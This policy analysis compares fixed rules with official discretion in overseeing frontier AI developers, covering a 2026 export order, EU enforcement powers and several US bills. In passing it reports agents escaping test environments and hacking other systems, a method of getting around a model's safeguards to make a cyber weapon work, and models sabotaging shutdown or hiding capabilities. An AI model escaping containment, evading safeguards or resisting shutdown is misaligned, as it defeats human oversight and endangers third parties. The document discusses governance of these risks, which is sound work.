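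5. Reasons: the official explains in writing how the facts met the trigger.
6. A hearing: the company can answer the evidence before the decision or, in an emergency, soon after it.
7. Review: an independent court can examine the decision and overturn it.
8. A proportionate remedy: the measure goes no further than the danger requires.

A judge or journalist can reduce the list to four questions. Could the company have known beforehand what would prompt the state to intervene? Would a rival in the same position face the same measure? Can the company respond to the evidence before an independent reviewer? Is the measure the mildest one that would deal with the danger? Few real measures would get a clear yes to all four, but the questions help identify what is wrong with them.

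### How precise a rule should be

In law, a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write but less to interpret and apply.

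Suppose a precise rule on releasing AI models costs $50 million to develop and $1 million to apply to each release, while a general duty of care costs $5 million to write and $4 million to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after 15 releases, which takes six months if the large developers together make 30 a year. But if the technology changes so fast that officials must rewrite the rule every four months, the duty of care is cheaper. These invented figures leave out the harm from mistakes, such as a rule that catches a harmless model or misses a dangerous one. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours rules.

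Rule-based scrutiny can include standards, provided the state publishes them in advance and somebody independent applies them. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that governments start with broad safety principles, supervise closely how developers follow them, and write more specific rules as regulators learn. That is sensible for a young technology, but vague principles leave officials more room to be harsh to one company and lenient to another, so those officials should have no quarrel or contract with either.

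### MetLife and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators designate large financial companies other than banks for stricter supervision if their distress could threaten US financial stability. The council published guidance in April 2012 on how it would decide. In July 2013 it told the insurer MetLife that the company was under detailed review. Over the following year, staff met the company 12 times and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. The council held a hearing, voted 9–1 to designate MetLife in December 2014, and gave the company about 300 pages of reasons.

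MetLife thus had far more chance to reply than Anthropic had before the Pentagon excluded it. A federal judge in Washington still struck down the designation in March 2016. Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, found three faults:

- The guidance had committed the council to assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. The council simply assumed that MetLife was in distress, and denied that it had changed its approach.
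- The guidance defined a threat as one severe enough to do significant damage to the broader economy. The council added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife, including $30.6 billion in one kind of security, but never estimated how much they would actually lose.
- The council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, although the company argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it weaker.

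The case does badly on the first question, because the council didn't follow the criteria, even though MetLife could read them in advance. On the second, the council had also designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2016), and only MetLife sued. The case does well on the third, because an independent judge examined the evidence and overturned the decision. Nobody could answer the fourth, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the requirements for designated insurers.

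The judgment is less secure as a precedent than it looks. *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'* (Lambert, 2016) reported that the Treasury secretary strongly disagreed with it and that the government planned to appeal. The two sides settled in 2018, so the appeals court never decided whether Collyer was right. Her demand for an estimate of losses would also be hard to meet for AI, because there is no record of AI disasters to base one on. If courts required such an estimate for every frontier model, they would rule out most precautions.

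An agency should publish only criteria that it can apply, and then apply them. An AI agency that promised to calculate the probability of a catastrophe would lose in court. If it promised instead to act when a model passed a specified test, it could show that the model had passed. In 2023 the council openly rewrote its own guidance so that it no longer had to assess the likelihood of distress or weigh costs first.

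MetLife's case also lends some support to critics of rules, because 17 months passed between the first notice and the designation. A frontier model could become obsolete during a review of that length.

### Rules for dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory worker with white-supremacist links, bought plague bacteria by mail order. Federal law did little to stop such a purchase. Congress responded the next year by regulating the transfer of certain pathogens, and in 2002, after the anthrax letters, it extended the controls to possession.

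The resulting programme lists materials, such as the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, and sets duties for whoever holds them. A laboratory must register, let the FBI screen the people who will have access, admit inspectors and report any loss or theft. These duties are the same whether a university criticises or praises the government. Officials must review the list at least every two years and can change it sooner. In November 2021 the health department added laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses with immediate effect, and took public comments afterwards.

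The comparison is limited because a laboratory normally knows whether it holds the Ebola virus, while a developer may not know everything its model can do. A similar AI law would have to list test results instead of materials, and officials would have to update it more often. Fair rules do not guarantee safety, either. In 2015 the US Army discovered that one of its registered laboratories had been sending out live anthrax by mistake for about a decade. The programme is good evidence that a state can control something very dangerous without singling anyone out, but weaker evidence that the controls work.

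### The case for discretion

Rules written for older AI models can fail to cover the dangers of newer ones. For example, AI models solved one simulated network the first time it was used, so a law tied to that test would already be out of date.

Companies also adapt to thresholds. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, an unusual number of firms stop growing at 49. A developer could train a model to score just below the threshold on a published test while keeping most of the skill the test is meant to measure. An official with wide discretion could still treat that model as dangerous.

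Some of the evidence has to stay secret. A spy agency might learn that a hostile group is using a particular model, but could not publish this without revealing its source. An exact description of a test of a model's hacking ability might also help hackers. The state can still publish what the test measures and what score matters. Courts can also let lawyers with security clearances see secret evidence, as American courts did in the cases of detainees at Guantánamo Bay.

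Another argument is that a state that waits for good rules may lose the ability to act. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI, and considers five almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Others build up gradually, such as society's dependence on AI and the political influence of AI companies. Because no clear signal will mark the point of no return, he recommends acting early. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, similarly warn that governments that start preparing only when the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

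This argument supports acting early much more strongly than it supports acting without rules. Most of Barnett's recommendations apply generally, such as tracking chips and making all developers report their models' capabilities. Winter and Bullock want definitions that regulators can update faster than Congress can amend a statute, which would also solve much of the problem of outdated rules. The argument also needs some limit, because an invisible point of no return could justify almost any measure at any time. It best supports measures that are cheap and easy to reverse.

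Dean Ball, by contrast, told 80,000 Hours that his main concern was that society would lock itself into a bad arrangement by regulating too soon. He said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". The plague case suggests that reactive government can still make fair rules, since Congress responded to one man's purchase with a law that applied to everybody.

### The export order of June 2026

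The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market shows how discretion works in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

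Law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

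The order fails on the first of the four questions because Anthropic could hardly have predicted it. The bureau in charge of export controls had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside those controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality.

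The order also seems to fail the second question, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking skills. Yet *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, from Schneier on Security, advises assuming that the other frontier models are at most a few months behind.

Independent review was weak as well. The export statute exempts decisions from the ordinary law of judicial review, so a company can mainly argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. At a hearing in July, the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, said other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

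The answer to the fourth question depends on whose account is right. If Anthropic refused to repair a serious flaw, the government had tried something milder first. But a ban on all foreign users was a crude response to one method of evading the safeguards. After about two and a half weeks of negotiation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the controls were withdrawn, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

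The order did have the advantage of speed. If Sacks was right about the danger, acting within hours may have prevented attacks, and a review as long as MetLife's would have been useless.

### Emergency powers written in advance

A legislature can provide that speed without leaving everything to an official's judgement. It can grant emergency powers and specify what triggers them, what they allow, when they end and who reviews them. In an early example, the Roman republic could appoint a dictator in a crisis, normally for no more than six months.

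Officials may come to treat such powers as normal. American presidents must renew a national emergency every year, and every president since Carter has renewed the one he declared over Iran in 1979. An official who wants to extend such powers past their time limit should therefore have to present fresh evidence to a court or win a vote in the legislature, rather than just sign a renewal.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after certain incidents. These include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or a model's unintended conduct killing at least 10 people or causing $100 million of damage. The order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must report it to Congress. The developer has 48 hours to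 ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but must obey in the meantime.

The bill meets most of the eight requirements but has three significant gaps. An order would have no expiry date. A request for reconsideration would fail automatically if the Secretary did not respond within five days. The emergency power applies only after an incident, and nothing that happens during structured testing counts as one. If a test showed that a model could kill hundreds of people, the Secretary could not use this power until an incident occurred outside testing, such as the model resisting a shutdown or hiding what it could do.

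### A dangerous test result handled two ways

Suppose government testers find on a Monday that a model already on sale can disable a simulated hospital network in seven of ten attempts, even with its commercial safeguards on. Two rivals sell models of similar ability that nobody has tested on such a network. In the table, the reactive response is modeled on the June order, and the rule-based response follows a hypothetical statute that fills the gaps in Lieu's bill.

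| Step | Reactive response | Rule-based response |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The testers tell the Commerce Secretary, who consults whomever he chooses | The testers tell a technical agency, which repeats the test within 48 hours while the company watches |
| Authority | A law on exports | A law on frontier models with a published trigger: success in at least half of the attempts, with safeguards on |
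| First measure | On Friday a letter demands a licence for all foreign users, and the company switches the model off for everyone | On Wednesday a written order makes the company block such requests from unvetted customers, while hospital security teams keep access |
| What rivals must do | Nothing | Run the same test within a week, and accept the same limits if their models reach the trigger |
| What the company can contest | Mainly whether using a model over the internet is an "export" | The design of the test, the number of successes and the size of the remedy, with a court ruling within ten days |
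| How it ends | The Secretary decides that he is satisfied | A repaired model falls below the trigger in a new test, or 30 days pass and the agency cannot show a court that the danger remains |

The rule-based response is no slower in this case, because the legislature has already done the slow work of writing the rules. It also protects hospitals better, because under the reactive response an attacker who loses one model can switch to either of the others, and the hospitals lose a tool for finding their own weaknesses.

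The second test matters because ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 40% would succeed at least five times in ten attempts about 37% of the time, but it would do so in two separate sets of ten only about 13% of the time. Under the reactive response, the company might never learn how many attempts the testers made.

The advantage shrinks if nobody foresaw the danger. Suppose the model cannot disable the network but can secretly alter patients' drug doses, and the published trigger covers only shutdowns. The statute would need a broader clause covering any credible and imminent threat to many lives. Because such a clause gives an official much more discretion, orders issued under it should expire sooner, perhaps after seven days. Neither response would do much about a model whose weights anyone can download. The government could then help most by warning the hospitals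 and helping them repair their systems.

### When the state is the danger

Officials can use scrutiny to punish critics. In 1972 President Nixon, angry with the *Washington Post*, predicted in a recorded conversation that the paper would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with links to Nixon, soon contested the licences of its two Florida stations, though the *Post* kept both. The law set a general standard, that a licence should serve the public interest, but it was vague enough to make the threat credible.

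A measurable trigger makes this kind of abuse harder. An official who wants to hurt one developer must find a test that that developer's model fails, and then impose the same limits on every other company whose model fails it, which may include companies the official favors.

Even precise rules leave officials to decide which violations to pursue. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if true, would violate the First Amendment. A company can prove selective enforcement only if it can see how the regulator treated other companies, which is a good reason to publish enforcement decisions and to give the regulator's staff a protected way to report pressure.

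Favours, which often take the form of exemptions, are harder to prevent than punishments because the company that receives one won't sue. Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas studied requests for exemptions from American tariffs on Chinese goods during Trump's first term, and found that companies that had donated to Republicans were more likely to succeed and those that had donated to Democrats were less likely. An AI law that let officials waive a test or approve "trusted" customers would create similar opportunities for favouritism, unless it set criteria for each exemption and let rivals challenge the decision to grant it.

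Legislation doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. In 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok and its Chinese parent company and required that the app be sold or banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it. Fuller's requirement that officials follow the rules is the hardest of his requirements to secure by writing more rules.

The greatest danger of scrutiny is that it gives one government control of a very powerful technology. Michael Froman, head of the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the June order showed that America can deny a frontier model to the rest of the world. He compares this to Iran's hold over the Strait of Hormuz, and expects some countries to prefer weaker models of their own to ones they could lose at any time.

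Rules help least here, because a government can concentrate power legally. Apartheid South Africa, for example, had detailed, published laws. A statute could meet all eight requirements and still make developers hand every new model to the security services first. People in other countries would have no vote on it and little chance of challenging it in court.

Limiting what the state may do with what it learns would help more. In the years before 2017, the US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so it could exploit it. Someone stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and attackers used it in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts. Government testers of AI models will discover many such flaws. The law should require them to tell whoever can fix the software, and should keep the testing agency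 separate from intelligence agencies, the military and agencies that buy AI. It should also let testers examine a model without keeping a copy of its weights.

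## Laws, bills and voluntary accords for overseeing developers

In early December 2026 the United States had no federal statute on frontier models, although the government had forced two off the market for more than two weeks that summer. Three states and the European Union had passed laws, six companies had signed an accord with the White House, and three rival proposals in Congress would each let the government block a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. There is much less agreement on who should check them or whether an official should be able to stop a release.

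### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It places its heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

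| | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same | Providers of general-purpose models sold in the EU; more duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Disclosure and testing | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Technical documentation for all; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, cyber security and incident reports |
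| Who checks | No routine inspector | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Power over a model | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws do well on generality, notice and review. They name no company, a developer can read them before it trains a model, and the state has to win in court to collect a penalty. But they give officials no way to act on what they learn, even when a report arrives quickly.

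California also lets each company decide what its framework contains. The law may therefore reward developers for promising little or being vague, since such promises are harder to break. The $1 million penalty is also small for a large developer. A company with $65 billion in yearly revenue, roughly Anthropic's level in 2026, takes in that much every eight minutes.

Two less noticed provisions of SB 53 may matter more than the fine. One forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether they are reassurances or warnings. The other protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, so an employee who thinks a launch is reckless can report it instead of resigning.

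### European powers since August 2026

European developers of general-purpose models, and foreign developers that sell in Europe, have had legal duties since August 2025. The European Commission could do little to enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model.

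The fine is much larger than California's. Three per cent of $65 billion is about $2 billion, which a developer of that size could not treat as a routine expense.

The Commission has more discretion than an American attorney general, because it can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training used less computation than the threshold. A code of practice published in July 2025 reduces the uncertainty by describing one way to comply. OpenAI's blueprint for American legislation lists US companies' signatures on the code among the existing foundations for a federal law, though Meta refused to sign. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The procedure is slower than an emergency order, because officials would normally ask for information, then test the model, and only then restrict it.

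### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The first serious use of these powers may concern the agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought a research exemption put such testing outside the law.

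Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. If an agent escaped while a company was testing an unreleased model, the company's lawyers could plausibly argue that the exemption applies.

The Commission could answer in at least two ways. Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a live intrusion into somebody else's network could count as such testing. However, the act defines this testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the hacking. Article 55 offers a better answer because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, a duty that would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt.

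Much probably depends on which model was involved. If the developer had already put it on the European market, later tests did not come before release, and the exemption no longer seems to apply. The company has a much better case if the model was purely internal. The dispute exposes a weakness in the law, which was written mainly around products and may not cover what a company does with a model before selling it.

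### Testing before release in the United States

CAISI, a Commerce Department body, tests models before release under agreements with their developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set it up in its present form. No statute created it, so until Congress gives it a basis in law, a later secretary could abolish it with a memo. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that the House's June draft would have provided that basis.

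Sharing models before release is also voluntary under the executive order of 2 June 2026, so the legal basis for government testing is formally the developer's consent.

An agreement is less voluntary when a developer may face consequences for refusing it. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI (2026)). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing.

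Members of Congress have struggled to learn what authority the government is using. In August, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) criticized the administration's haphazard responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The senators' *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) asked which laws the administration meant to invoke and which of at least seven bodies, including CAISI and the National Security Agency, made the decisions. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked about the legal basis of the June restrictions, according to Quiver's *Liccardo, Bipartisan Lawmakers Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*.

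"De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on developers, but developers would fare better under a real licensing system. An applicant for a licence normally knows what to submit, which official decides and where to appeal. The American arrangement can delay a model without specifying any of these. ARI wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for pausing or prohibiting a model, which would protect developers as well as the public.

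### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest providers of computing to developers, did not sign the accord.

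The SI Force, the White House task force that oversees the accord, adopted its charter on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force ordered a report on cyber security, biological risks and control of models, but did not discuss any new laws or rules. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents, although no rule defined what counts as late.

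*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies accepted deadlines for their promises on 3 December. By 31 December, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

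The accord's advantage is speed, since it would put auditors in place three months after the signing, but it sets no deadline for them to finish. Although Trump has called the accord "morally binding", its pledges are voluntary and there is no stated penalty for breaking them. A company that never signed has no obligations under it. Without common standards, a demanding audit and a superficial one could both meet the December deadline.

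The choice of officials is also a problem. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael is building the system companies will use to report breaches and other incidents. Michael wrote the Pentagon's assessment that Anthropic was a security risk, so the company may hesitate to report its most serious incidents to him.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

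Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in September, including many to help the industry grow. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an early and unusually strict bill in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have barred developers from releasing an advanced model, even as open weights, unless they took part in testing by the Energy Department, with penalties of at least $1 million a day.

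The main House effort began with the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to "independent verification organizations", private assessors licensed by CAISI. These assessors would have reported to CAISI at least twice a year. If one judged a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block its release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

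Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty in the July version:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
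- A developer that also has more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years publishes a framework, registers with the government and undergoes a yearly audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years also hires a licensed assessor, who can see its unredacted records at any time.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a test of the model with a test of the company. Unlike California, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not satisfy the law with vague promises. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. A developer could pay its auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other.

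The bill's best feature is its emergency power, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, sale or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million a day. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about $178 million a day and might be willing to pay the penalty, which is presumably why wilful violations would also be crimes.

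No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would largely prevent a repeat of the June export letter, which came with few of these protections. An official might still avoid the limit by citing another reason, such as military intelligence.

One weakness in the July drafting is that the assessor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the benefits are worth $50 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1% and fails if it is 10%, but nobody can yet estimate the chance that precisely. An order based on such a judgement could fail in court, as MetLife's designation did.

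The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds for computation and spending but not lower them. That protects smaller firms, but better methods keep reducing the computation a dangerous model needs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that a single line in the definitions creates the official who must run the system. That official would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, with no existing staff.

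*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Developers would have less notice of what the law requires under a duty of care than under a list of tests.

### Licences, resident inspectors and limits on pace

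In September, Senator Adam Schiff argued that AI companies need truly independent monitors inside them and that legislation should require every company to have them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The day before, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published their draft SAFE AI Act. Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

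*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Main control | A licence for each model before release | Binding federal safety standards | Assessment by outside bodies, with no binding federal safety standards |
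| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Limits on pace | None reported | CAISI could require them | None reported |
| Consequences for a developer | An unapproved model stays off the market | Civil penalties, blocked releases, and liability for a model's unintended actions against outsiders | Blocked models; the July version also had daily fines |
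| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Only the MONITOR Act would license models. In the FRONTIER Act, "licensed" refers to the assessors. Only the SAFE draft would put government inspectors inside developers, to test models before internal use as well as before sale. The European dispute over research shows why internal use matters.

The SAFE draft is also the first of these bills to address the pace of development directly. It would let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits "on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", and to maintain a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Altman and Brockman have also proposed limits on capability, but theirs would depend on agreement among the labs.

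A limit on inputs, such as the computation in a training run, is easier to check than a limit on capability, but capability can still grow quickly under it as methods improve. If CAISI let a developer double its computation each year, and better methods made each operation three times as productive, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, effective computation would still grow sixfold. A limit on capability would avoid that problem but needs a measure that developers cannot game, and OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about one measure. The power to set these limits is worth having in reserve, but Congress should require CAISI to publish its measure before using that power.

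There is a good case for both private and government testers. The *Washington Examiner* piece defends private assessors because the necessary tests do not exist yet, and competing bodies might invent better ones. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing one proposed framework, argues that with about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also warns that a testing requirement can be enforced only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test. A shortage of testers would delay every developer's products under a licensing law, whereas under the SAFE draft it might overstretch inspectors but would not hold up every release, because the draft does not require a permit for each one.

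Developers have also been writing legislation. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. After safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthropic said it would revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

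### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Generality | Advance notice | Independent review | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Strong | Strong | Strong, in state courts | Quick reports, but no power to act on the model |
| EU AI Act | Strong, with some discretion over which models count | Fairly strong | Strong, in EU courts | Moderate |
| White House accord | Weak; it covers six signatories | Dates, but no common standards | None | Three months to hire auditors |
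| US export orders | Weak; the June letter named one company | Weak | Weak | Hours |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Strong | Mixed, because of the risk–benefit test | Strong | Immediate in an emergency; a year for frameworks and audits |
| MONITOR Act | Strong | Depends on the criteria for a licence | Normally available for agency decisions | As fast as the testers can work |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Strong | Depends on standards not yet written | Its sponsors promise due process | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

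The two fastest existing American tools are also the weakest on fairness. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE draft could largely avoid this trade-off between speed and fairness. Ted Lieu's bill usefully adds a requirement that developers keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)), since an order to stop a model would have little effect if the company could not carry it out.

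### Federal and state law

Federal preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have done this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Supporters fear that developers will have to obey dozens of conflicting laws. The Office of Rep. Gabe Evans published a letter from lawmakers warning that a "patchwork" of state rules threatens American leadership in AI and citing Colorado's broad AI law as an example.

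The clause had critics on both sides. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts" (ArcaMax). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* noted that many state laws, such as those on companion chatbots, would have survived, but the three frontier laws might not have.

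The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause to state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Policy Gradients, a newsletter, praised it for leaving states their authority over how people deploy and use AI. The sponsors' summary named the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target, although the wording barred states from imposing "new" obligations. By December the position had reversed, and none of the three bills displaced stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE draft "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

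Conflicting state laws on frontier safety are so far more a future risk than a current problem. California and New York use nearly the same definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually satisfy both. The objection to a patchwork of state laws would be much stronger if ten states each demanded a separate audit or claimed the power to block a model. Congress could reserve blocking and licensing for the federal government, make one audit valid in every state, and leave states free to require more disclosure.

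If a federal bill preempted state laws as soon as it passed but its own duties began a year later, developers would have fewer obligations during that year than they have now. A fair preemption clause would displace a state duty only once an equally strong federal one had taken effect.

### Cost, China and late start dates

Paperwork is unlikely to hurt the companies these bills cover. The highest level of the July FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would add 1.5% to that spending. Delay could cost much more. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth at a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, a month's delay would postpone or lose about $540 million in sales. Cost is therefore a stronger objection to the MONITOR Act than to audits, and a licensing law should set the regulator a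 deadline for each decision.

Publishing a framework or admitting an inspector takes little time away from research, but a limit on pace could take a lot, so competition with China is also a stronger objection to the limit. In July, AISI estimated that open models were only four to seven months behind the leaders in cyber skills. If a limit delayed American companies by more than that and Chinese companies did not slow down, American inspectors might soon be unable to examine the most capable models. One reply is that some Chinese developers are probably learning from American models, so slowing the leaders may also slow their followers, though nobody knows by how much. A limit on pace is easier to defend when it is brief, responds to a specific danger, or forms part of an agreement that Chinese developers also keep.

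Late start dates are the more serious fault. Most of the SAFE draft would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, a delay Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If AI's cyber capabilities keep doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, they will grow about fourteenfold before the main duties begin. The sponsors can reply that a regulator needs time to hire staff and write sound standards, and that emergency orders would be available almost at once. These points justify delaying standards and licences, but hardly incident reports or safety frameworks, which the largest developers already prepare for California.

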